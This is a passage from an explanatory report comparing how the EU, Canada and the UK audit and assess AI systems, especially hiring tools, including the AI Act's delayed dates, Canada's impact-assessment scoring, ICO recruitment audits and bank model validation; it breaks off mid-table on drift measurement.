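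The standards are late. In July 2026, less than a month before most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply, EU lawmakers were still citing the delay as a reason to postpone those rules. A provider can't rely on a standard until the Official Journal publishes its reference, so anyone preparing for December 2027 will need to check which references have been published.

Until standards or common specifications exist, a company selling a biometric system covered by the Act must have a notified body assess it. A company selling a hiring tool can still approve its own product, but has no official standard to check it against.

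Standards also involve political choices. Engineers can describe how to calculate an impact ratio, but deciding how large a gap is acceptable is a judgement about fairness. Companies can usually afford to send more people to standards meetings than charities can. The Act partly accounts for this problem by allowing the Commission to write common specifications itself if the standards are late or don't adequately address fundamental rights. Following those specifications creates the same presumption as following the standards.

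### Why the dates moved

The AI Act became law in August 2024. Its high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act so that the start dates would depend on when standards and other guidance were ready, with final deadlines of December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

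Business groups wanted more time but disagreed about how to set the date. Niestadt reports that SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted to tie it to the standards, while CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, preferred fixed deadlines. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, was concerned about any delay. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million in administrative costs, a figure that excludes any harm to people during the delay. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered its amendments technical.

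Under the final law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties begin on December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reason for these dates is that standards, guidance and national authorities were late, which threatened to raise companies' costs too far. The law was published on July 24 and entered into force on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Fixed dates make planning easier, but the duties will begin even if some standards are still missing.

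The Omnibus also lets deployers, and providers of systems that aren't high-risk, use specially protected data under the same strict conditions to look for bias. Somewhat larger companies can now use the simplified documentation previously meant for small ones. The Commission's AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of many systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large platforms.

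One transitional rule, which could matter more than any of these, exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. According to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union, a single unit lawfully sold before the deadline covers later units of the same model. A provider could launch a ranking tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers without a conformity assessment, as long as it made no significant design changes. Most providers update their software too often to benefit for long, but the rule gives them a reason to delay improvements. The exemption ends on August 2, 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

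### Two impact assessments

Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council would have to assess the ranking tool before using it to recruit staff, but an ordinary private employer wouldn't.

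The council would describe how and how often it planned to use the tool, which groups the tool could affect, what harm they might suffer, who would oversee it, and what would happen if things went wrong, including how people could complain. It would then send the results to the national authority on a standard form. It could reuse an earlier assessment from a similar case, or one by the provider, but would have to update the information when circumstances changed.

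The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires organisations to carry out a data-protection impact assessment when their use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. A private employer would probably need one for the ranking tool. The employer would assess whether its use of the data is necessary and proportionate, what risks it creates and how to reduce them. It would have to consult the data protection authority only if a high risk remained despite its precautions.

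The data-protection and fundamental-rights assessments overlap, since a score that discriminates also involves personal data, but they start from different questions. Collecting applicants' home addresses without a good reason is primarily a data-protection problem. If a council gave rejected applicants no way to complain, its fundamental-rights assessment would have a gap even if it handled their data perfectly. Under the Omnibus, a deployer can copy relevant parts of one assessment into the other.

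The organisation that wants to use the tool writes both assessments, so neither is an independent audit. Neither law generally requires the organisation to publish the full document or measure selection rates.

### Yearly audits of very large platforms

The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. This applies to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them as very large. The auditor examines whether the service has met its duties under the law, which include assessing "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights, and taking steps to reduce them. These duties extend to the algorithms that recommend posts, products or jobs.

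The platform chooses its auditor, but the law limits the choice. The auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. It needs expertise in risk management and the relevant technology. The platform has to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions, which is far more than auditors get in most voluntary audits.

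For each duty, the auditor must reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants use. The overall opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative conclusion makes it negative. A platform that met 40 duties and failed one would get the same overall opinion as a platform that failed all 41. A financial auditor would normally give the first platform a qualified opinion and the second an adverse one.

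If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the platform has a month to report how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. It can reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes what it will do instead. It must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit, but can remove confidential information.

Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did most of the audits, and several platforms received negative overall opinions. The auditors were evidently willing to criticise the companies that paid them, but the overall opinions give little indication of how serious the failures were. Readers have to look for that in the conclusions on each duty, in reports that can run to hundreds of pages.

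Critics doubt that the audits are thorough enough. An auditor can fairly easily check whether a platform has a working complaints system, but it is much harder to judge whether the platform has done enough to protect teenagers' mental health, because nobody has agreed on how much harm is acceptable or how to measure it. The auditor may instead just check that the platform held the right meetings and followed its own procedures. Accounting firms may also have little experience of testing recommendation algorithms.

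The audits will soon matter more for AI, because the Omnibus makes a very large platform's risk assessments and audits the starting point for examining any AI system that is part of it. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act, but a shallow audit could leave regulators with a poor initial understanding of both the platform and its AI. As a safeguard, the Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request platform data to study systemic risks. Unlike the auditors, these researchers aren't paid by the platform, and they can test outcomes that an auditor may have examined only through documents.

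## How Canada scores and peer-reviews government systems

Canada's most detailed rules for checking AI apply to the federal government. Most federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire before they use a new automated system to make or support decisions about people, and they must publish the results. Above a certain score, experts must review the system before launch. These duties come from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee in charge of federal administration, introduced in 2019. Private companies have no comparable duty under federal law.

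### Which systems count

The directive covers about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies to any system that helps to make an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes a system that only gives an official a score or a summary, even if the official makes the final decision. A department therefore couldn't avoid the directive by giving the ranking tool's score less weight, which is how an employer in New York City can avoid that city's rules. The guide lists AI résumé screening as an example of a covered use. Hiring came into scope in April 2023, when the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended the rules to internal services.

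A system can be covered whatever technology it uses. A few simple rules written by staff are covered if they replace human judgement, but a program that only applies an age limit set by law is not. A pilot is covered if its results affect real people.

The directive doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the Canadian Armed Forces, or systems that a department bought or built before April 2020 and hasn't significantly changed. National security systems are also exempt, although under the guide, departments should follow as many of the requirements as they safely can.

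### How the score works

A department completes the questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers still describe the system it built. The current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation (safeguards and consultation), worth up to 77, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page.

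The raw score is the department's risk points as a percentage of 169. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% of the raw score. The final percentage determines the impact level.

Suppose a department wants to use the ranking tool for its own recruitment and gets 98 risk points. The raw score is 98 ÷ 169, or 58%, which is level III. If the department also gets 62 of the 77 mitigation points, or 80.5%, the risk score falls to 98 × 0.85 = 83.3 points. That is 49% of the maximum, which is level II.

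The table shows some of the duties at each level under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Who makes the final decision | Notice to the public | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | Plain-language notice | None |
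| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | Notice and a published description of the system | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | Notice and a published description of the system | Treasury Board |

Staff training requirements also become stricter at each higher level. But every level requires testing the data and the model for bias before launch, monitoring the results, and telling people how they can challenge a decision.

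The deduction would move the ranking tool from level III to level II, where it could reject applicants by itself. At level III, a person would have to make the final decision, and the deputy head would have to approve the system.

### Weaknesses of a self-scored questionnaire

With 61 mitigation points instead of 62, the department would have 79% of the maximum, get no deduction and stay at level III. A team just short of the threshold has a strong incentive to find one more answer to improve, whether or not the change makes applicants safer. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department could also earn the full deduction without consulting anyone.

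Departments are told to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question. This makes sense for mitigation, because a department shouldn't get credit for safeguards it can't confirm. But it rewards ignorance on the risk questions, because a department that doesn't know how long the harm from a wrong decision would last gets fewer risk points than one that knows it would last for years.

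The weights are debatable as well. The questions about the decision and its impact on people are worth 60 points, or 36% of the maximum. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them would reach only level II if it scored nothing on the other questions, though most systems that harmful would score points there too. The questions about data are worth 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impact.

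The deduction probably matters most at the bottom of the scale. A raw score from 26% to 29% falls below 25% after the deduction, which moves the system from level II to level I and removes the need for peer review. A department can therefore be exempted from outside review because of its own claims about its safeguards, which the review would have tested.

The deduction is defensible because real safeguards reduce risk and departments should have a reason to adopt them early. The questionnaire also makes project teams talk to lawyers and privacy officers before they spend most of the budget. But a fairer version would reduce the score gradually, treat unknown risks as high, and require a reviewer to confirm any deduction that changes the impact level.

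The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, warns that scores from tools like this can create risks if people make errors or misread them. It also notes that Canada has adjusted the scoring as it added questions. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation, so a score of 45% on that version may not be equivalent to 45% today.

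### Peer review

For a system at level II or above, the department must choose qualified experts to review it, and may pay them. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* says reviewers can come from government, universities, civil society groups or private firms, and should normally have at least five years of relevant experience. They must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including payment, earlier work on the system, and personal or professional ties. The guide recommends reviewers from outside the department, and warns that two departments that review each other's systems may look biased.

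The department gives the reviewers its completed AIA and supporting documents, such as the origin of the data, the model's performance, the bias tests and the instructions for staff. Reviewers should also have access to the model where possible. They start by checking the AIA's answers against the evidence. If they find discrepancies that would require a new AIA, they stop until the department has dealt with them, because the impact level determines the department's duties. This check is the best protection against departments scoring their own systems too low, but it misses systems wrongly scored at level I, because those don't require peer review.

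The reviewers then examine matters such as data quality, fairness, privacy, security and whether the model suits its purpose. The guide suggests allowing one to three months. Reviewers don't necessarily have to reproduce the department's results. For the ranking tool, they might read a table of selection rates without recalculating them from applicants' records, though a careful reviewer would recalculate at least some.

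The final report separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. At level IV, the experts must produce at least two independent reports. Before launch, the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program considers the findings and the department's response. The reviewers have no veto, and the department can reject a recommendation if it explains why.

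The department must publish the report in English and French before launch. If security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure, it can instead publish a plain-language summary and justify the omission. The department is encouraged, but not required, to publish its response, so readers may learn that a reviewer found a serious fault but not whether anyone fixed it. This is still more outside scrutiny than the EU requires before a hiring tool goes on sale.

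### The amendments of June 2025

The Treasury Board amended the directive on June 24, 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the aims as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The questionnaire also gained more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts.

The proposals behind the amendments show more clearly what officials thought was wrong. One stated goal in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) was to "increase and verify" compliance. Under the proposals, an assistant deputy minister would approve each AIA before publication and submit a summary of how the system met the directive's requirements. Departments now have to approve their AIAs.

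The draft wording in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) also required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and every case in which staff overruled the system, and to use these records to correct faults. Such records would be more useful to an auditor than a general promise of human oversight. The draft added accuracy to the required tests, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists accuracy testing among the duties that now apply at every level. But the draft also proposed removing the duty to release government-owned source code, because no other federal policy still required it.

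Systems from before the amendments had until June 24, 2026 to comply, as Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, explains.

### What the public can learn

Anyone can read the published assessments. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that handles Employment Insurance work is 20 pages long. It lists the duties that follow from the score, then gives the department's answer to each question. The department had no duty to train staff, plan for outages or get special approval, which is consistent with level I. A critic can dispute a single answer, which is impossible when an organisation publishes only a final grade.

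The answers can still lack detail. Several questions proposed for the current version ask whether a department has tested the system's performance for different groups, and a reader can't tell from a "yes" what the test found. A rejected applicant might learn that the department had looked for bias in the ranking tool but not that women were selected at two-thirds the rate of men. The fuller evidence is more likely to be in the peer review, which isn't required for level I systems.

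Since November 2025 the government has also published a register of its AI systems, which it calls an early version and plans to replace. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions, and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. They argue that the register presents AI as reliable tools rather than as decisions people might want to contest, because it describes the technology but obscures the judgement, training and handling of uncertainty that staff need to run it. They studied only the register's descriptions, so their findings don't show how well officials use AI.

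The register can't show how many departments break the directive. It includes AI that isn't used in decisions about people, while the directive also covers simple software that isn't AI. As with missing audits in New York City, a missing AIA may mean that the department ignored the rules or that the rules don't apply. The Treasury Board's staff oversee compliance, and the 2023 text set no fixed penalty for a breach, leaving the Treasury Board to choose the consequences. Officials proposed publishing a yearly summary of departments' compliance reports, which would help, but departments would still be reporting on themselves.

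### The failed AI act and the new privacy bill

The government also tried to regulate private companies. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27 of June 2022, would have required businesses to assess and reduce risks of harm and bias from AI. The bill died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended after Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation. Etemad reports that in June 2026 the government confirmed it would use narrower measures instead of another general AI law. Banks and medical device makers already have separate federal guidance.

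One of those measures is Bill C-36, a privacy bill introduced on June 15, 2026. It would require companies to disclose their use of automated systems and explain decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect". The Privacy Commissioner could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, and the law firm Gowling WLG notes that certain offences could cost up to C$25 million or 5%. According to Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), the bill covers personal information used in commercial activities and information about some employees, so it might not apply to most private employers' hiring tools.

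The bill had not moved past first reading by early September, according to the IFEBP's *Canadian Legislative Scorecard*. Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, expected the autumn session to determine whether it would pass.

### Quebec and Ontario

Quebec has gone further than the federal government. Since September 2023, its privacy law, known as Law 25, has required private companies to tell people when they make a decision about them using only automated processing of their personal information. If the person asks, the company must also explain what information it used and the main factors in the decision. The person can also ask for a human to review the decision. If the ranking tool automatically rejected an applicant in Montreal, she could use the law to find out why. But if a recruiter made the final decision, even hurriedly, the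 employer could argue that these duties didn't apply.

Law 25 also requires a privacy impact assessment, which the company carries out itself, for automated systems that process personal information. Etemad points out that the law's accuracy requirement applies to the records and not to the model's performance, so an employer could meet it by using correct résumés even if the ranking is badly biased.

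Since January 1, 2026, Ontario has required job postings to disclose any use of AI in hiring. Applicants do not learn from this disclosure whether anyone has tested the software.

In November 2024, Ontario passed a law that provides for public bodies to publish information about their use of AI, manage its risks and set clear lines of accountability. As of July 2026, the province had not issued the regulations needed to bring these duties into effect. In May, its Auditor General published a special audit of the provincial government's use of AI. The audit found unrepresentative bias testing, staff using unsecured tools, and a completion rate of about 3% for training in responsible AI.

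## How the United Kingdom relies on regulators and an assurance market

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Regulators apply existing laws to AI, so an employer that uses the ranking tool must follow the data-protection and equality rules that cover other ways of choosing staff. The government also wants more companies to hire independent firms to check their AI systems, and is trying to help that market grow. No UK law requires private employers to commission bias audits, but the data-protection regulator can order an examination, and courts can rule against a public body that never looked for bias.

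### What the data-protection regulator can demand

Résumés contain personal data, so the ranking tool comes under the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law. The ICO can impose an audit by serving an "assessment notice". This lets its staff enter premises, see specific documents and watch how an organisation handles data, according to Data Protection Report's *UK data protection reform* (2025).

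The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added to these powers. According to the UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet*, the ICO can now order an organisation to commission and pay for a report to help an investigation, and can make people attend interviews. An "approved person" writes the report, much as outside experts do for financial regulators. The ICO could, for example, make the ranking tool's provider pay an approved statistician to examine how the tool scores men and women. Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lists the power as in force since February 5, 2026. In June the ICO said in *One year on* (2026) that it aimed to publish guidance before using its new powers, but could use them sooner in the most serious cases.

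### The audits of recruitment tools

The ICO's main audits of AI hiring tools were voluntary. Between August 2023 and May 2024, it examined companies that develop or supply software for finding, screening and selecting candidates. In *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the ICO described them only as "several" providers and developers, so it is hard to know how much of the market the audits covered. The auditors made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part (ICO, 2024).

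Many of the companies tested for bias, often using the American four-fifths rule. But some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain "protected characteristics", the traits covered by equality law. Several providers tested for bias using guesses about candidates' gender and ethnicity, often based on their names. The ICO concluded that the guesses were too inaccurate for this, and that providers often made them without a lawful basis or the candidates' knowledge.

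One provider had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test, relying on the tool being "at least better than random". The tool produced only indicative grades, which recruiters could change. The ICO warned that this standard would usually be too low for a tool that makes decisions by itself. Other companies had built databases from millions of people's profiles on job sites and social media. One told people that it kept their profiles for a year, but it restarted the year with every update, so it kept most of them indefinitely.

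The auditors mainly read documents and interviewed staff, which works well for finding missing procedures but poorly for measuring bias in a tool's scores. They also left out generative AI, so the results are of little use for judging tools built on large language models. The ICO later followed up with the companies that had significant outstanding problems and confirmed that they had started work on its recommendations.

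### Impact assessments and automated decisions

The UK kept the EU's requirement for data-protection impact assessments after Brexit, and the 2025 Act left it in place. As in the EU, organisations carry out the assessments themselves. When one is needed, the ICO expects both providers and employers to complete it, update it as the AI changes, and include any trade-offs between privacy and other interests.

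The Act relaxed the rules on significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Employers can now use such decisions more widely, though tighter limits apply to decisions that rely on specially protected data, such as health records. Employers must still tell applicants about the decision and allow them to contest it and ask for a person to intervene.

Some employers apparently don't realise that these safeguards apply to them. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*, its 2026 report on automated hiring, and found that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" (quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*). If the ranking tool rejects everyone who scores below 70 and no recruiter looks at those applications, the tool is making the decision, even if the company's policy is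 that people decide.

The employers in this study had all volunteered, as SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) notes, so they may not be typical. The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations that it thought were probably making automated decisions about jobseekers. All of them committed to act on its recommendations, according to the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026).

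### Equality law and the Bridges case

The Equality Act 2010 forbids indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact in American law. If the ranking tool put women at a particular disadvantage, the employer would have to show that using it was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Act covers sex, race, age and disability, but it doesn't require private employers to measure selection rates. The peer Chris Holmes writes in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* that the budget of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Act, has been frozen for more than a decade.

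Public bodies also have a duty to consider how their actions affect equality, including whether they could lead to discrimination. The best-known AI case on this duty concerns South Wales Police, who used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged them and won in the Court of Appeal in 2020.

The court held that the police had never done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, which the judges found understandable, but they held that this didn't relieve the police of their own duty. The police also pointed out that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it, but the court held that this wasn't enough because people also make mistakes in recognising faces. The court separately found that the rules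 gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force's data-protection impact assessment was deficient.

The police breached their equality duty because they hadn't properly checked the software for bias, although the judges did not find that it was biased. A city council that wants to use the ranking tool should therefore get evidence about bias before it signs a contract, and should probably choose another product if the provider refuses to supply it. But the court didn't specify a test or a pass mark, or require an outside auditor, and the duty doesn't apply to ordinary private employers.

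### Public records of government algorithms

Central government departments, and agencies that deal directly with the public, have to publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard for software tools that interact with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Each record names the team responsible and describes the tool's purpose, its data, its part in the decision, the human oversight and the known risks.

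This requirement is government policy, not a statute. Police forces and local councils can publish records but don't have to, so the standard would not have made South Wales Police disclose its cameras. Departments describe their own tools, and unlike Canada's questionnaire, the records don't produce a score or trigger a peer review. The records still help journalists and researchers, who need to know a tool exists before they can ask good questions about it.

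### A plan to grow the market

Beyond these legal duties, the British approach depends on organisations choosing to have their AI checked. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) sets out how officials hope to make such checks more common. It estimates that more than 524 companies work in the UK's AI assurance market, which employs about 12,500 people and contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, which would require growth of about 30% a year.

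The government says third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market, so the figure of 524 is not a count of independent AI auditors in the UK. The roadmap also cites a 2024 analysis that identified only 161 UK-based assurance firms.

It lists four barriers to growth. Customers can't easily judge the quality of assurance services, partly because technical standards are still developing. Assurance firms struggle to find people who understand both the technology and the law. Companies are reluctant to share confidential information with auditors, and many don't know what an auditor needs. There is also too little funding and collaboration to develop new tests, even though AI is changing quickly.

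The government considered three ways to improve quality:

| Model | What it would certify | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | Individual practitioners | Customers could identify people with recognised skills | Depends on training and qualifications that are still developing |
| Process certification | A method, such as a particular kind of bias audit | Different firms would work more consistently | Slow and costly, and could fix methods in place before experts agree on them |
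| Accreditation | The assurance firm | Customers would have evidence that a firm is competent and impartial | Few suitable standards, and firms offer very different services |

The government chose to start with professionalisation because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. It was cautious about certifying methods partly because of experience in cybersecurity, where approval under one international scheme, the Common Criteria, took an average of six months to a year and many firms opted out because of the cost. The government also thought it might be too early for a regulated industry body, so it planned to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. It would consider certifying individuals later, probably starting with auditors.

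A certificate could show an employer that an auditor knows how to test for bias, but not that the provider had supplied enough data or that the auditor's firm didn't also sell the provider advice. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, welcomed the plan in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) but called the way auditors do the work "equally important". It said auditors could already use ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard for work outside finance, but that it was debatable whether this would be enough.

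### What the plan had produced by late 2026

The consortium meant to build the profession started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap appeared. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, chairs it. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals, so it isn't neutral. The trade association techUK leads the industry advisory group, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (techUK, 2026).

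The consortium has three tasks for its first year: the code of ethics, the skills framework and a map of the information that auditors need from their clients. The map could be especially useful to a small employer, which could copy it into its contract with the provider. In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) described all three tasks as still under way.

The government also promised an £11 million innovation fund for new ways to assess highly capable AI. It planned to open the first round in spring 2026, but techUK's programme for a September 28 meeting still listed a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". A new Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory, is meant to advance the fund's aims by making results from different tests easier to compare.

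### Checking the certifiers

The UK's national accreditation service, UKAS, has made more visible progress, though mostly with one kind of certificate. It assesses the organisations that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, partly by watching them at work. In November 2025, BSI became the first certifier UKAS accredited for this standard, according to BSI (2025). ISOQAR had also been accredited by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA is accredited too. In 2025, UKAS listed seven certifiers in its first group and said 12 more were applying.

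UKAS has also begun to accredit organisations that certify individuals. The roadmap described it as a problem that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued the existing certificates of skill in AI assurance. In August 2026, PECB (2026) became the first body accredited to certify people who set up or audit AI management systems.

Accreditation makes these certificates more credible, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still covers only the provider's management system, not the ranking tool's results.

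### Who a voluntary market misses

The government argues that its approach protects the public without holding back innovation. It told the House of Lords in June that regulation and growth are not a trade-off, and it promoted a planned law that would create "sandboxes", where businesses can try out new products under supervision (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Existing regulators know their own industries and can act without waiting for Parliament to agree on a definition of AI. Data-protection and equality law also apply no matter how much weight a recruiter gives an AI tool's score. Customers may create demand for audits too. According to techUK, investors and insurers increasingly ask for evidence of assurance, and some buyers make AI governance a condition of the contract. But techUK has an interest in presenting the market as healthy, because many of its members sell technology or assurance.

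A voluntary market mainly covers companies that are willing to be checked. A provider that suspects its tool is biased has the most to lose from an audit and can choose not to commission one. The ICO's hiring audits had the same weakness, because every company in them had agreed to take part. The ICO could use its new power to order reports on providers that refuse. That would reach some unwilling companies at little public expense, but the ICO would first have to open an investigation, and the reports would cover only data protection.

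In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a broader remedy: an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It called the current law "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation. It also objected that developers can pass legal responsibility to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less money and are less able to spot the risks. The ICO had found providers of hiring tools trying to shift responsibility this way.

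The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 18, 2026) lists further gaps in the rules for advanced AI, including the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims and of legal powers to access models and stop dangerous systems. The UK's AI Security Institute still tests models only by agreement.

### A British AI bill will have to wait

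Ministers have not ruled out legislation. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the Commons committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But the government's reply to the human rights committee, published on November 20, stressed the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

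On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told senior MPs that he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four proposed guardrails, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. Burnham suggested that these experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to UK Parliament's *Oral evidence* (2026).

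When MPs asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that agreement on international principles should come first, Business Quarter reports. He hopes to reach it at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he accepted that governments might need to introduce some safeguards sooner. The government has given no timetable for a bill. A cybersecurity bill already before Parliament could be used to add some requirements, but Burnham acknowledged that it doesn't fully cover AI.

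International rules would make it harder for developers to avoid checks by moving abroad. But Britain will be asking other countries to accept independent checks that its own law doesn't require. The proposals also mainly cover the most advanced models, so even if the G20 adopts them on schedule, a British employer could still use the ranking tool without an independent bias audit.

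## Reviewing models in banks and insurers

A large British bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan faces closer checks than an employer that uses one to rank job applicants, because the bank's regulator expects people independent of the developers to review the model. Banks have practised this review, called model validation, longer than any other industry. A bad model can lose a bank a lot of money, and regulators let some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses.

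That history affects what reviewers look for. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other US bank regulators, defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A credit model could turn away reliable borrowers from one ethnic group for years without costing the bank enough for a validator to notice. A bank therefore needs to test for bias as well, even if the same team does both jobs.

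### Before the first loan

Suppose a bank builds a credit-scoring model that predicts each applicant's chance of defaulting, or failing to repay, within a year. The bank first enters the model in its inventory. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), lists what an entry should contain, including the model's owner, reviewer, version, data sources, approved uses, limitations and next review date. Listing the approved uses matters because another department may start using the score for something the reviewer never considered, such as setting credit card limits.

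The bank then gives the model a risk rating, which determines how thoroughly and how often reviewers examine it. The Federal Reserve's guidance bases the rating on the model's importance to the bank and its inherent risk, which is higher when the model is more complex or its data is weaker. A model that approves $2 billion of loans a year would rate high, and one that predicts queues at branches would rate low. Banks rate their own models, so they are tempted to score low, as Canadian government departments are. Under E-23, the reviewer can challenge the rating.

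Next, the reviewer judges the model's conceptual soundness, which is whether its design and data make sense for its purpose. The developers might have trained it on loans from years when interest rates were low. Or they might have recorded "months since last missed payment" as zero for people who had never missed one, which makes the safest borrowers look like people who have just missed a payment. The reviewer should test the model on loans the developers didn't use, including loans from a later year. Some faults remain hard to detect because, as in hiring, the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

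Validation normally comes before first use. The US guidance allows exceptions for urgent business needs if the bank limits how it uses the model or monitors it more closely until the model is validated.

### Comparing predictions with defaults

Once the loans are a year old, the bank can compare the model's predictions with what happened. This is called back-testing, and it is one form of outcomes analysis.

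Suppose the model predicted a 2% default rate on 5,000 loans, which is 100 defaults, and 130 borrowers defaulted. If defaults are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is

√(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 9.9

The excess of 30 is therefore about three standard deviations. If the 2% prediction were right, 130 or more defaults would occur only about once in 500 times, so the validator has good grounds to say that the model underestimated the risk.

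But defaults aren't fully independent, because a recession or a factory closure affects many borrowers at once. Suppose the true default rate averages 2% but varies from year to year with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The standard deviation of the number of defaults is then about 27, and a year with 130 defaults would be bad but not unusual. Before concluding that the model is wrong, a validator should look at several years of results and check whether other lenders also had a bad year.

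A model can also predict the total number of defaults correctly but fail to tell safe borrowers from risky ones. Suppose the bank expected 25 defaults among the 2,500 borrowers the model rated safest and 75 among the other 2,500, but saw 50 in each group. The total is exactly the 100 expected, but both groups defaulted at the same rate. The validator therefore has to compare expected and actual defaults within each band of scores as well as in total.

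If the model fails, the bank can rebuild it or recalibrate it, for instance by raising all its predictions by 30%. Recalibration would help if the model ranks borrowers correctly but is too optimistic about all of them. It wouldn't correct a model that ranks them in the wrong order. The US guidance sets no threshold for failure, so the bank should choose one before it sees the defaults.

### Detecting drift

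Back-testing a one-year prediction takes at least a year. In the meantime, the bank can monitor whether its new applicants resemble the ones it used to build the model. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of applicants in each score band then and now:

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose the bank originally divided applicants into four equal bands, and their shares have since changed:

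| Score band | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
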